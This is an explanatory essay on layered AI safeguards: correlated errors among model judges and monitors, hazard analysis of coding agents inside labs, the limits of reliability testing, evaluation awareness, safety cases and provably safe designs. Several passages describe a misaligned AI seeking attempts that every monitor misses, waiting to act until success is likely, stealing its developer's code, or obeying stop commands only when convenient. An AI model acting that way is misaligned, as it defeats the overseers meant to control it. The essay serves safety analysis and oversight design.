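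Testing can't easily show how independently a set of safeguards fails. A few thousand attempts are enough to measure a miss rate of 1 in 100 fairly well. Three safeguards with that miss rate would jointly miss 1 in a million if they failed independently, but showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that would take about three million attempts without a joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

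### When language models check one another

Cost used to discourage people from writing the same program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models write code cheaply. Developers also use language models to check other models' work, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

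Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, two unrelated models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. κ is 0 when models agree no more than unrelated models would, and its maximum is 1.

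Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This weakens the case for expecting better models to be better safeguards for one another, because each may miss less, but the others may also miss a larger share of what it misses.

Researchers asked nine models to mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge is poorly placed to catch a mistake it would make itself. One judge marked 71% of a smaller sister model's answers as correct and 67% of a rival's, although the rival had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

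*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

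*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of nine models from seven families. The formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the questions were about the meaning of sentences and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But the panel was still equivalent to fewer than three independent judges on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

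The newest models do no better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies. Each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These figures imply that when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. The equivalent figure is 6% in the beta-factor example, where a 5% common cause was enough to ruin the calculation.

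Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But variety can reduce accuracy when it comes from less accurate members. On that test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three leading models alone.

All these studies measured how models answer questions or mark answers, not how they detect dangerous behaviour. Nobody was trying to deceive the judges, and a monitor looking for theft or sabotage might have different weaknesses. Given these results, though, anyone who multiplies the miss rates of several AI monitors together needs to show that the monitors miss things independently.

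### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The methods developers use to align models can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai considered seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. The table shows their judgements for five of the techniques and four of the conditions.

| Technique | The model pretends to be aligned | AI systems collude | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over |
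|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate outputs and training rewards the better ones | May fail | Not affected | May fail | May fail |
| AI feedback: another model does the rating, using written principles | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Debate: two models argue and a person picks the winner | Not affected | May fail | May fail | May fail |
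| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter a concept inside the model | May fail | Not affected | Not affected | May fail |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have little more protection against these conditions than one who used a single technique. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because each covers conditions that defeat the other. But none of the five works reliably if good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations, so combining them would still leave that gap.

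Dung and Mai also considered two techniques with fewer weaknesses but a higher "safety tax", meaning they cost more money or reduce performance more. One of them, Scientist AI, is the only technique of the seven that they thought would still work if training failed to carry over. They expect companies to avoid such techniques for fear of falling behind competitors.

The paper calls its analysis exploratory and bases it on reasoning from published work, with no new experiments. The results show only whether a technique may fail under a given condition, so two techniques that share a condition could still fail in different cases. For one technique, the paper's discussion and table disagree about whether deception is a problem. The analysis is therefore useful for finding likely common causes of failure, but nobody could derive a value of β from it.

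### Why an adversary changes the calculation

The reasoning so far assumes that attempts to get past the safeguards arrive at random. A hurricane would hit the city where a company keeps both copies of its data only by chance, but an intelligent attacker would target that city deliberately. If a misaligned AI system worked against its safeguards, as defenders of the distinct-problem view fear it might, it would have a reason to look for the kind of attempt that every safeguard handles badly.

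In the earlier example, the three safeguards let through 1 attempt in 800 on average, but 1 in 8 of the hard ones. An adversary that can tell which attempts are hard will make only those. Each attempt then has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding, and the adversary has about an even chance of succeeding within five attempts.

Better average performance may not help. If engineers improved the safeguards so that none ever missed an easy attempt, each one's overall miss rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This would look like a major improvement on a test with the usual mixture of attempts, but the adversary's chance of success would still be 1 in 8.

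In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the forgotten 180-degree angle made one program fail in only 231 of the million random cases, but an enemy who knew about the fault and could control the radar's input could have triggered it every time.

An average correlation can mislead in the same way. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the panel's average correlation can fall even as its majority decisions become less reliable. Someone who checked only the correlation might conclude that the panel had improved.

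Designers therefore need to find the worst kind of attempt before an adversary does, and test how the safeguards perform together on it. They can hire people to search for weaknesses, but a failed search only shows that those people didn't find one. An adversary's knowledge is imperfect too. If it can't tell which attempts are hard to stop, its chance of success moves back towards the average across attempts, so keeping information about the safeguards from it helps somewhat.

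### Safeguards of different kinds

Defenders of layered safety have a good reply to the evidence about similar models, which is to use different kinds of safeguards. A physical limit on what a machine can do, a person's approval, and an outside institution's power to halt a project tend to fail for different reasons. The limit may wear out, the person may be tired, and the institution may lack funding, but there is no obvious reason for all three to happen at once.

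A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can be worth more than a good one of the same kind. The three safeguards described earlier, with a 5% common cause, together miss about 5 attempts in 10,000. Replacing one of them with an unrelated safeguard that also misses 1 in 100 lowers the joint miss rate to about 6 in a million. Even if the unrelated safeguard misses 1 in 10, the joint rate falls to about 6 in 100,000.

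People's judgements seem to vary more than models'. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was equivalent to between four and six independent judges on similar questions, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate is approximate because it treats the people as interchangeable.

Safeguards that look different can still share a hidden cause of failure. If a person approves actions after reading an AI monitor's summary, an error by the monitor may defeat both safeguards. A company's launch deadline could lead its engineers to loosen a limit, its reviewers to hurry and its auditor to accept weaker evidence, all at once. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers search systematically for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them or make them less likely.

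### What happens after a blocked attempt

The figure of over 99% for 10,000 attempts applies if nobody reacts to the thousands that fail. But a blocked attempt is also a warning. If just 1 in 100 blocked attempts leads people to shut the system down permanently, the chance that it ever succeeds falls to about 5%, even with the common cause. If they shut it down after the first blocked attempt, the chance is 0.05%.

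This is probably the strongest reply to the pessimistic calculation, because it requires only a better response when safeguards work, not better safeguards. Two of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe rely on it. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, but each needed a safe state to fall back on and couldn't detect an error that both programs made identically.

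For an AI system, people also have to recognise a blocked attempt as a reason to stop. Ordinary mistakes will trigger the same alarms, and shutting down a useful system is expensive. If the operators in the example treated each shutdown as a false alarm and restarted the system 20 times without fixing anything, the chance of an eventual breach would rise from 5% to about 64%.

Attackers also face compounding odds. A plan with 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, succeeds only about 36% of the time. But the steps can share a common cause of success, which improves the attacker's odds. Stealing an administrator's password might make most of the later steps easy, so the plan may have only two or three real obstacles.

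Stopping after a blocked attempt helps only if there are failed attempts to notice. An agent that causes harm by accident will usually produce many small failures, since it isn't waiting for the right conditions. A capable adversary might make only one attempt, when it expected to succeed. Its operators would then have no earlier failures to warn them, and their safety would depend on whether the combined safeguards stopped that attempt.

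## Can the methods of safety engineering find and measure the risk of losing control?

Safeguards protect people only against dangers that somebody has thought of, and measuring how much they protect requires knowing how often they fail. Safety engineers' methods for finding hazards transfer to AI fairly well. Their methods for measuring failure rates transfer much less well, because the failure people most want to rule out, loss of control, would be rare, has never happened, and may depend on whether the AI system can tell a test from real use.

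### Finding hazards when nothing breaks

Many methods of hazard analysis start with the failure of a part and trace its consequences. They could easily have missed the fault in the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both worked as specified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's STAMP model, starts instead with how a process is controlled. Its users assume that an accident happens when the person or system meant to keep the process within safe limits doesn't do so, even if every part works.

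Suppose a company has an AI agent that updates its servers overnight, and an engineer on duty can stop it. An STPA would go like this:

1. *Losses.* The analysts list the outcomes that the company and its customers would not accept, such as the permanent loss of customers' records.
2. *Hazards.* They describe states of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. One is that the agent is changing the servers and nobody can stop it in time. Turned round, this becomes a rule that somebody must always be able to stop the agent before it does permanent damage.
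3. *Control structure.* They draw a diagram of who controls what. The engineer gives commands to the agent, the agent gives commands to the servers, and alerts and logs carry information back up.
4. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, they ask when giving it, or not giving it, would be dangerous.
5. *Loss scenarios.* They work out why each of those things might happen.

For the unsafe control actions, analysts go through the same four possibilities for every command. Applied to the engineer's stop command, they look like this:

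| Problem with the command | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The engineer doesn't give it. | The agent goes on deleting records. |
| The engineer gives it when it does harm. | The agent stops while moving records and leaves them split between two servers. |
| The engineer gives it at the wrong time. | The agent stops after it has deleted the records. |
| The engineer keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. | The agent restarts before anyone has found the fault. |

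The stop command could come too late in several ways. The engineer may have known about the problem but needed permission from a manager who was asleep. The alert may have sat in a queue for half an hour. The engineer may have sent the command promptly, but over a network that the update had slowed. Or the agent may have stopped at once while another program it had started went on deleting. No part has broken in any of these cases, but each calls for a different change. The company could let the engineer act alone, deliver alerts within a minute, give the stop command its own connection, and make it end everything the agent has started.

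The analysts didn't need to know why the agent was deleting records. The same changes help whether it misread an instruction, had a bug in its tools or was pursuing a goal of its own. That is a considerable advantage when nobody can see much of what happens inside a model. But analysts still have to think of the scenarios, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, acknowledge that no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding them all.

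There is some evidence from ordinary software that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a trial at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. If the analysis had been done earlier, the company could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Mylius tried the method on a harder case, an AI agent that might secretly be trying to steal its developer's code. He started from a published outline of an argument that a company could use such an agent safely, and he found possible causes of failure that the outline hadn't made explicit. Some were technical, and others concerned people and organisations, such as commercial pressure to keep the agent running after an attempted theft. This shows that engineers can use hazard analysis on a system that may be working against them,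 which weakens one premise of the distinct-problem view, that safety engineering relies on parts that cooperate. The outline was never meant to be complete, so the exercise doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods, and Mylius doesn't say that it is.

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to sort the causes of loss of control more generally. In one of their scenarios, an AI system obeys a stop command only when doing so serves its own goals. They point out that engineers have already applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who together know and can do far more. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but employees can't copy themselves or work thousands of times faster than their managers, and Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ from people in speed and in how widely it could deceive. They studied only a simple arrangement,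 leaving out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question whether their framework would work for AI far beyond human ability.

### The controls at a generic laboratory

In June 2026, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues tested these methods in more detail in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They examined an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Such an agent may be able to change the software its developer uses to train and test AI models, perhaps including itself. The researchers had no access to a real company, so they described a generic one based on developers' published safety policies and reports, and on the law. They assumed that this company already had restricted permissions, automated monitors and human review of code, and asked what could still go wrong.

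Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the risk of losing control as a number. Other researchers have done this for cyberattacks that use AI by splitting an attack into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results. A standard catalogue of attackers' techniques supplies the steps, and decades of records help researchers estimate the probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues concluded that every stage of this procedure fails for loss of control. There is no agreed list of steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are too immature to make up for this. The team therefore looked for hazards without estimating how likely each one was.

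To study governance, they used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA that engineers use to check a written plan before the system is finished. For every control, the plan should specify who exercises it, over what, and how that person learns whether it worked. The published documents were incomplete or inconsistent on about 50 points.

The documents were fairly specific about monitoring and technical limits but much vaguer about who is in charge. Four tasks had no named owner:

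- deciding what the model may access, including whether its access should grow over time;
- assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model when people lose confidence in it;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments and the summaries, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who produces them. The documents also described mechanisms that block an agent's commands or confine it to a restricted environment, but not who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. If nobody maintains the rules, exceptions can accumulate for months, and reviewers who check one code change at a time may never notice how much the agent can now do.

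Carlucci and colleagues emphasized that an executive in charge of safety can expand deployment by letting staff use a new model before its full audit is finished, but they found no one named as having the authority to reduce deployment. Their own list of controls, however, includes that executive's power to restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling. This narrows the gap somewhat, but no one is visibly responsible for deciding to pull back a model that people are already using.

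People inside a company may know a name that its public documents leave out, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But a regulator can't check an arrangement that the company hasn't described.

One danger their STPA identified is a shutdown command that arrives too late, and companies' own figures make that plausible. OpenAI has reported that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. An agent that took one action per second would take 1,800 in that time. At Anthropic, according to the documents the researchers collected, people review roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. Monitoring nearly everything helps people find out what happened, but it doesn't by itself let them interrupt an agent that works quickly.

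The researchers also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary work can wear down controls that were initially sound. In one pattern, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, grant a few more exceptions and review more code per day. Each decision is sensible, but the same pressure drives them all and together they weaken the safeguards, causing a slow common-cause failure. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight, because engineers tuned the monitors to the old model.

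In another pattern, the agent writes more and more of the company's code, including the tests. People then judge its later work by the standard of its earlier work, which makes any consistent bias harder to see. The last pattern comes from the explanation that an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check that the code does what the agent describes, instead of asking what else it might do. More time for review wouldn't necessarily help, but the company could have someone review the code before seeing the explanation.

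None of these patterns requires an AI system with bad intentions, and a company could act on all of them now. The patterns are good evidence for the architectural view, at least for internal use, but weaker evidence that the dangers are actually present. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, while Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they expect that other analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They didn't rank the dangers because that would require records that only developers have.

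Two of their limits matter more for extinction. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent that was deliberately evading its monitors. The researchers also limited their analysis to the company, concentrating on stolen intellectual property and loss of control over the company's own code and infrastructure. They treated deaths outside the company as losses for society, which would need a larger-scale analysis. Their study can therefore help a laboratory keep control of its agents, but it doesn't trace what would happen to everyone else if the laboratory failed.

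### What a clean record proves

If a system runs without a failure after analysts find its hazards and engineers deal with them, the length of that run limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

If every trial has the same chance p of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of

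(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

The rule of three requires impractically long testing when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Civil aviation has long used a standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this standard still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the standard takes about 3 billion hours without a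 failure, or some 340,000 years for a single system running continuously.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, states that testing can hardly demonstrate such levels of reliability.

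Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in a form that is easier to apply. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of another million. Anyone who wants to be confident about the next million hours after such a test must have been almost that confident before it began.

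Engineers in other fields have good grounds for confidence in their designs. They make parts stronger than necessary, keep designs simple, and change them only a little from one generation to the next. Littlewood and Strigini thought that these practices worked less well for software. If a beam holds 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 10, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks nearly identical. Large neural networks have the same problem, and their developers can't read the program to look for the reason.

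A developer's record with earlier products is also of limited help. If a method has succeeded in all n of its trials and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For a company whose last ten models all proved safe, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be. This estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and people who worry about extinction worry that it won't.

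Finding and fixing faults improves a system with diminishing returns, because the faults that often cause errors tend to be found and fixed early, while the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Each repair might also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the hours of testing before a repair to the hours after it. AI developers regularly retrain or replace their models, which changes a system much more than a repair does.

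Reliable software is still possible. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand which systems will be that reliable.

### Running many agents at once

Aircraft computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for a failure in their example falls from 1.14 million years to 114 years. An AI company can run many thousands of copies of an agent at once, so it could accumulate hours of experience much faster than an aircraft manufacturer. The table shows how long it would take to complete 3 billion hours, and how often failures would occur if the true rate were exactly one per billion hours.

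| Agents running all the time | Time to complete the test | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 114,000 years |
| 1,000 | 342 years | 114 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 11 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4 months | 6 weeks |

Running a million agents would therefore solve the arithmetical problem that aircraft testers could not solve. But a developer that deploys a million agents also needs each of them to be safer. At a failure rate that would be excellent for an aircraft, the agents would together fail about nine times a year. That may be acceptable if a failure means a broken website, but not if it means a permanent loss of control.

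For everybody else, the relevant risk is that any of the agents fails. To show that a fleet has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in the coming year, the developer would have to run a fleet of the same size without a failure for about 3,000 years. The number of agents makes no difference, because adding agents increases the evidence and the danger in the same proportion. A developer can shorten this time only by testing many more agents than it deploys, or by testing them much faster than they work in practice.

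Another way to shorten the test is to give the system fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli compared systems that had to meet the same standard but acted at different rates, assuming that each test took a tenth of a second. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure in a system that handled ten inputs a second, 1.3 years if it handled one a day, and 16 days if it handled one a month. They warned that real systems that act rarely usually take longer to test than this. Flight controls can't act as rarely as once a day, but some safeguards around an AI agent can.

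Drills can measure how often an emergency stop fails when someone uses it, and 3,000 drills without a failure would show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A design that depends on a simple stop mechanism is therefore much easier to check than one that depends on the agent's good judgement at every moment. Johnson and Butler recommend something similar for aircraft in *Design for Validation*. They argue that engineers can accurately analyse the reliability of a critical system only if it has few interacting parts and those parts affect one another in simple ways. System design can thus make the risk easier to measure, although drills with a cooperative agent provide little evidence about one that resists.

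Someone also has to decide whether each trial failed. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A crash is obvious, but if an agent secretly adds a subtle weakness to a program, the record of that trial may look clean for years.

### When the trials differ from the case that matters

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted on this, and added that nobody knew how to test a program in one setting and predict its reliability in another. Aircraft engineers can record real flights and use them as test cases. To measure extinction risk, the trials would have to include an AI system with enough ability and access to take over if it tried, and running such a trial would create the danger it is meant to rule out.

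Observing a million agents repair websites for four months provides excellent evidence about how the model behind them repairs websites, but almost none about what the same model would do if it controlled a power grid and could prevent anyone from switching it off.

The problem is worse if the system can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during a single experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers can no longer assume this, and they may not notice every case in which a model has recognised a test.

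The recognised tests probably aren't a random selection, so testers may not be able to make up for them by keeping the remaining 79.4% of trials and running about a quarter more. A situation in which an agent suddenly finds an unguarded password to its own monitoring system looks much more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does. Testers may therefore lose mainly the trials that involve a chance to gain power.

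The formulas also assume that the chance of failure stays constant. A system that waited to act until it expected to succeed would break this assumption, because its developer should expect every hour before then to be uneventful, even over 3 billion hours.

Developers can respond by building tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder to recognise. They can also plant false opportunities in real work, so that an agent that wanted to misbehave could never be sure an opening was genuine. Both methods should help against systems of roughly today's abilities, and the second might deter an agent even if it suspected a trap. How long they would keep working depends on the gap in ability between the tester and the system, and we can't infer that from the clean record.

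Experts do offer probabilities of human extinction from AI, but these are judgements and not measurements of this kind.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers in several industries have to approve systems whose safety they can't fully measure. One tool they use is the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to make this argument, and can't rely on a lack of proof that the system is dangerous.

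Mylius explains how to build a safety case from an STPA. The top-level claim is that the system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The developer supports this by listing the losses that matter and claiming to have prevented each one. Those claims depend on others about hazards, the commands that prevent them, how those commands could become unsafe, and the scenarios that would cause this. The lowest-level claims are supported by evidence, which for the agent that updates servers might include a record of 3,000 drills in which the stop command ended every program the agent had started.

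This layout lets a critic challenge a particular line. If the drills never included an agent that had started programs on another company's computers, the critic can say so, and everybody can see which claims above that line are now in doubt. The developer can also see which parts to revise when the system changes. Mylius argues that a safety case can't give high assurance without a systematic search for hazards, because nobody would know what the case had left out. At the time of his study, none of the leading AI companies described such a search in detail.

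Safety cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. So they treated the document as a formality and did not look for the hazard that a proper analysis should have found.

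In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases for frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models. This requirement would partly answer Korzekwa's objection to ordinary product rules, which is that a dangerous system could cause harm before its release. But a safety case is harder to write before training begins, because there is no model to test. The evidence has to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the controls around the training itself.

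The simplest argument a developer can make is that its model is too weak to cause the harm. This requires a reliable measure of the model's ability, which is becoming difficult to get. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it got three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't consider them robust. If evaluators can't determine what a finished model can do, predictions about models that don't exist yet need a wide margin for error.

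Once a model is no longer clearly too weak to cause a loss of control, the developer has to argue either that its safeguards would hold against the model or that the model wouldn't try to get past them. STPA, drills and attacks by hired experts provide evidence about the safeguards. Evidence that the model wouldn't try comes largely from its behaviour in tests, and evaluation awareness weakens this evidence the most. A mathematical proof might provide stronger evidence for some parts of a system, though it would apply to a formal description and not directly to the system itself.

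A sound safety case for training would identify who can halt the training or pull back the model, and specify how quickly that person would learn of a problem. None of the published documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied identifies anyone with the authority to pause a model already in use. The case would also have to cover losses to people outside the company and specify when it expires, for instance after a change of model or a large increase in the agent's permissions, because the system may change enough within months that the case no longer describes it.

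Checking whether the case still holds requires regular data from inside the company. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so they recommend publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

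The case should also make clear where measurement ends. A developer might be able to show that its stop mechanism fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but have to rely on judgement for any stronger claim. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence, such as a good development process and a long test without failures, justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but not dramatically more. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers who couldn't demonstrate the reliability they needed would have to lower the requirement or stop claiming to have proved that reliability by experiment, and found neither option very appealing.

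Regulators can also refuse permission. Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because it would be so hard to secure their systems and rule out scheming by the models. If he is right, a strict requirement would halt the most advanced training until somebody found better evidence, while under a lenient one regulators would approve systems based on arguments that nobody could check. Barrett and colleagues see some value even in a failed analysis, because designers who can't find a workable control structure for a very capable system learn that they shouldn't build it.

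## Could an AI system be made safe by the way it is built?

Some people who worry about extinction want to prevent it with a different architecture. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, treat extinction as a real possibility, and their plan for avoiding it draws on Leveson's systems approach to safety. They think fine-tuning neural networks to behave well is inadequate, and would rather build systems that can't do certain things.

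Their proposal is one version of guaranteed safe AI, in which a system may act only if somebody can prove that the action meets a safety standard. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. Under Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, many limited systems would do the work of one general agent. Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI is still an agent, but it plans within built-in constraints. Unlike the others, LeCun dismisses fears of extinction.

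| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Intended guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | A model of the world, a specification, and a proposed action or program | Approval with a proof, or a refusal | The chance of breaking the specification stays below a stated limit. | The world model and the specification are right. |
| Scientist AI | Data labelled by source, and a question | A probability, or no answer | Training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that steers people towards serious harm. | Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. |
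| AI services | A limited task, with limited time and resources | A finished piece of work | No single system has enough scope to take over. | People control how the services combine. |
| Objective-driven AI | Observations, a task and a set of constraints | A plan | The plan breaks no constraint, as far as the system can predict. | The predictions and the constraints are accurate. |

### A tank that stays below its limit

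*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

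Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI system to decide when to let gas into a tank that may burst above 10 bar. The specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The world model contains four facts:

- The pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second while the inlet valve is open.
- The valve takes up to two seconds to close.
- The pressure doesn't rise once the valve has closed.
- The gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar.

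The engineers add a short program that reads the gauge once a second. If it shows 9.2 bar or more, the program closes the valve, whatever the AI system has chosen. Provided the tank starts nearly empty, the proof has four steps:

1. Whenever the program leaves the valve open, the gauge shows less than 9.2 bar, so the true pressure is below 9.3.
2. The pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar before the next reading, so it is still below 9.5.
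3. If the program now closes the valve, the pressure can rise by another 0.4 bar while the valve is closing. It stays below 9.9.
4. The pressure then stops rising, so it never reaches 10 bar.

The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the AI system, so it would hold for a neural network that nobody understands, or even for one that was trying to burst the tank. This is the approach's main attraction for people who worry about extinction. As Tegmark and Omohundro point out, even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system search for proofs and trust only the checker.

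### When the world model is wrong

Now suppose a contaminant gets into the tank and reacts with the gas, so that the pressure keeps rising after the valve closes. The tank may burst even though there is no mistake in the logic, because the proof applies only to a tank in which the pressure stops rising once the valve closes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this problem. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will really meet it with a probability of at least

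(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong in any given second, the guarantee for a year is only about 97%. To raise it to 99.9%, the engineers would need an ε of about 1 in 30 billion. They would have to get that number from tests and experience, because no proof can supply it, and such evidence rarely justifies claims about probabilities this small.

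Engineers can reduce the damage by watching for signs that the model is wrong. A rise in pressure after the valve has closed contradicts the model, so it could trigger a backup, such as a relief valve. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a monitor and backup because switching off the main system may be dangerous, as in a moving car. The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions. They also suggest letting approvals expire, so that the verifier only has to check a short period ahead.

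A static model may also become wrong as conditions change. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that agents keep learning about their surroundings while building a simplified model that a verifier can check. The paper cites early results for parts of this plan, such as ways to measure the error in a learned model.

People are much harder to model than tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, without predicting which of these they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe in every case. At the chemical plant, this could mean allowing for a worker who presses any button at any time. This approach works well if there are few buttons. But if the model allows for everything that eight billion people might do with a piece of advice, a verifier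 could hardly approve any advice.

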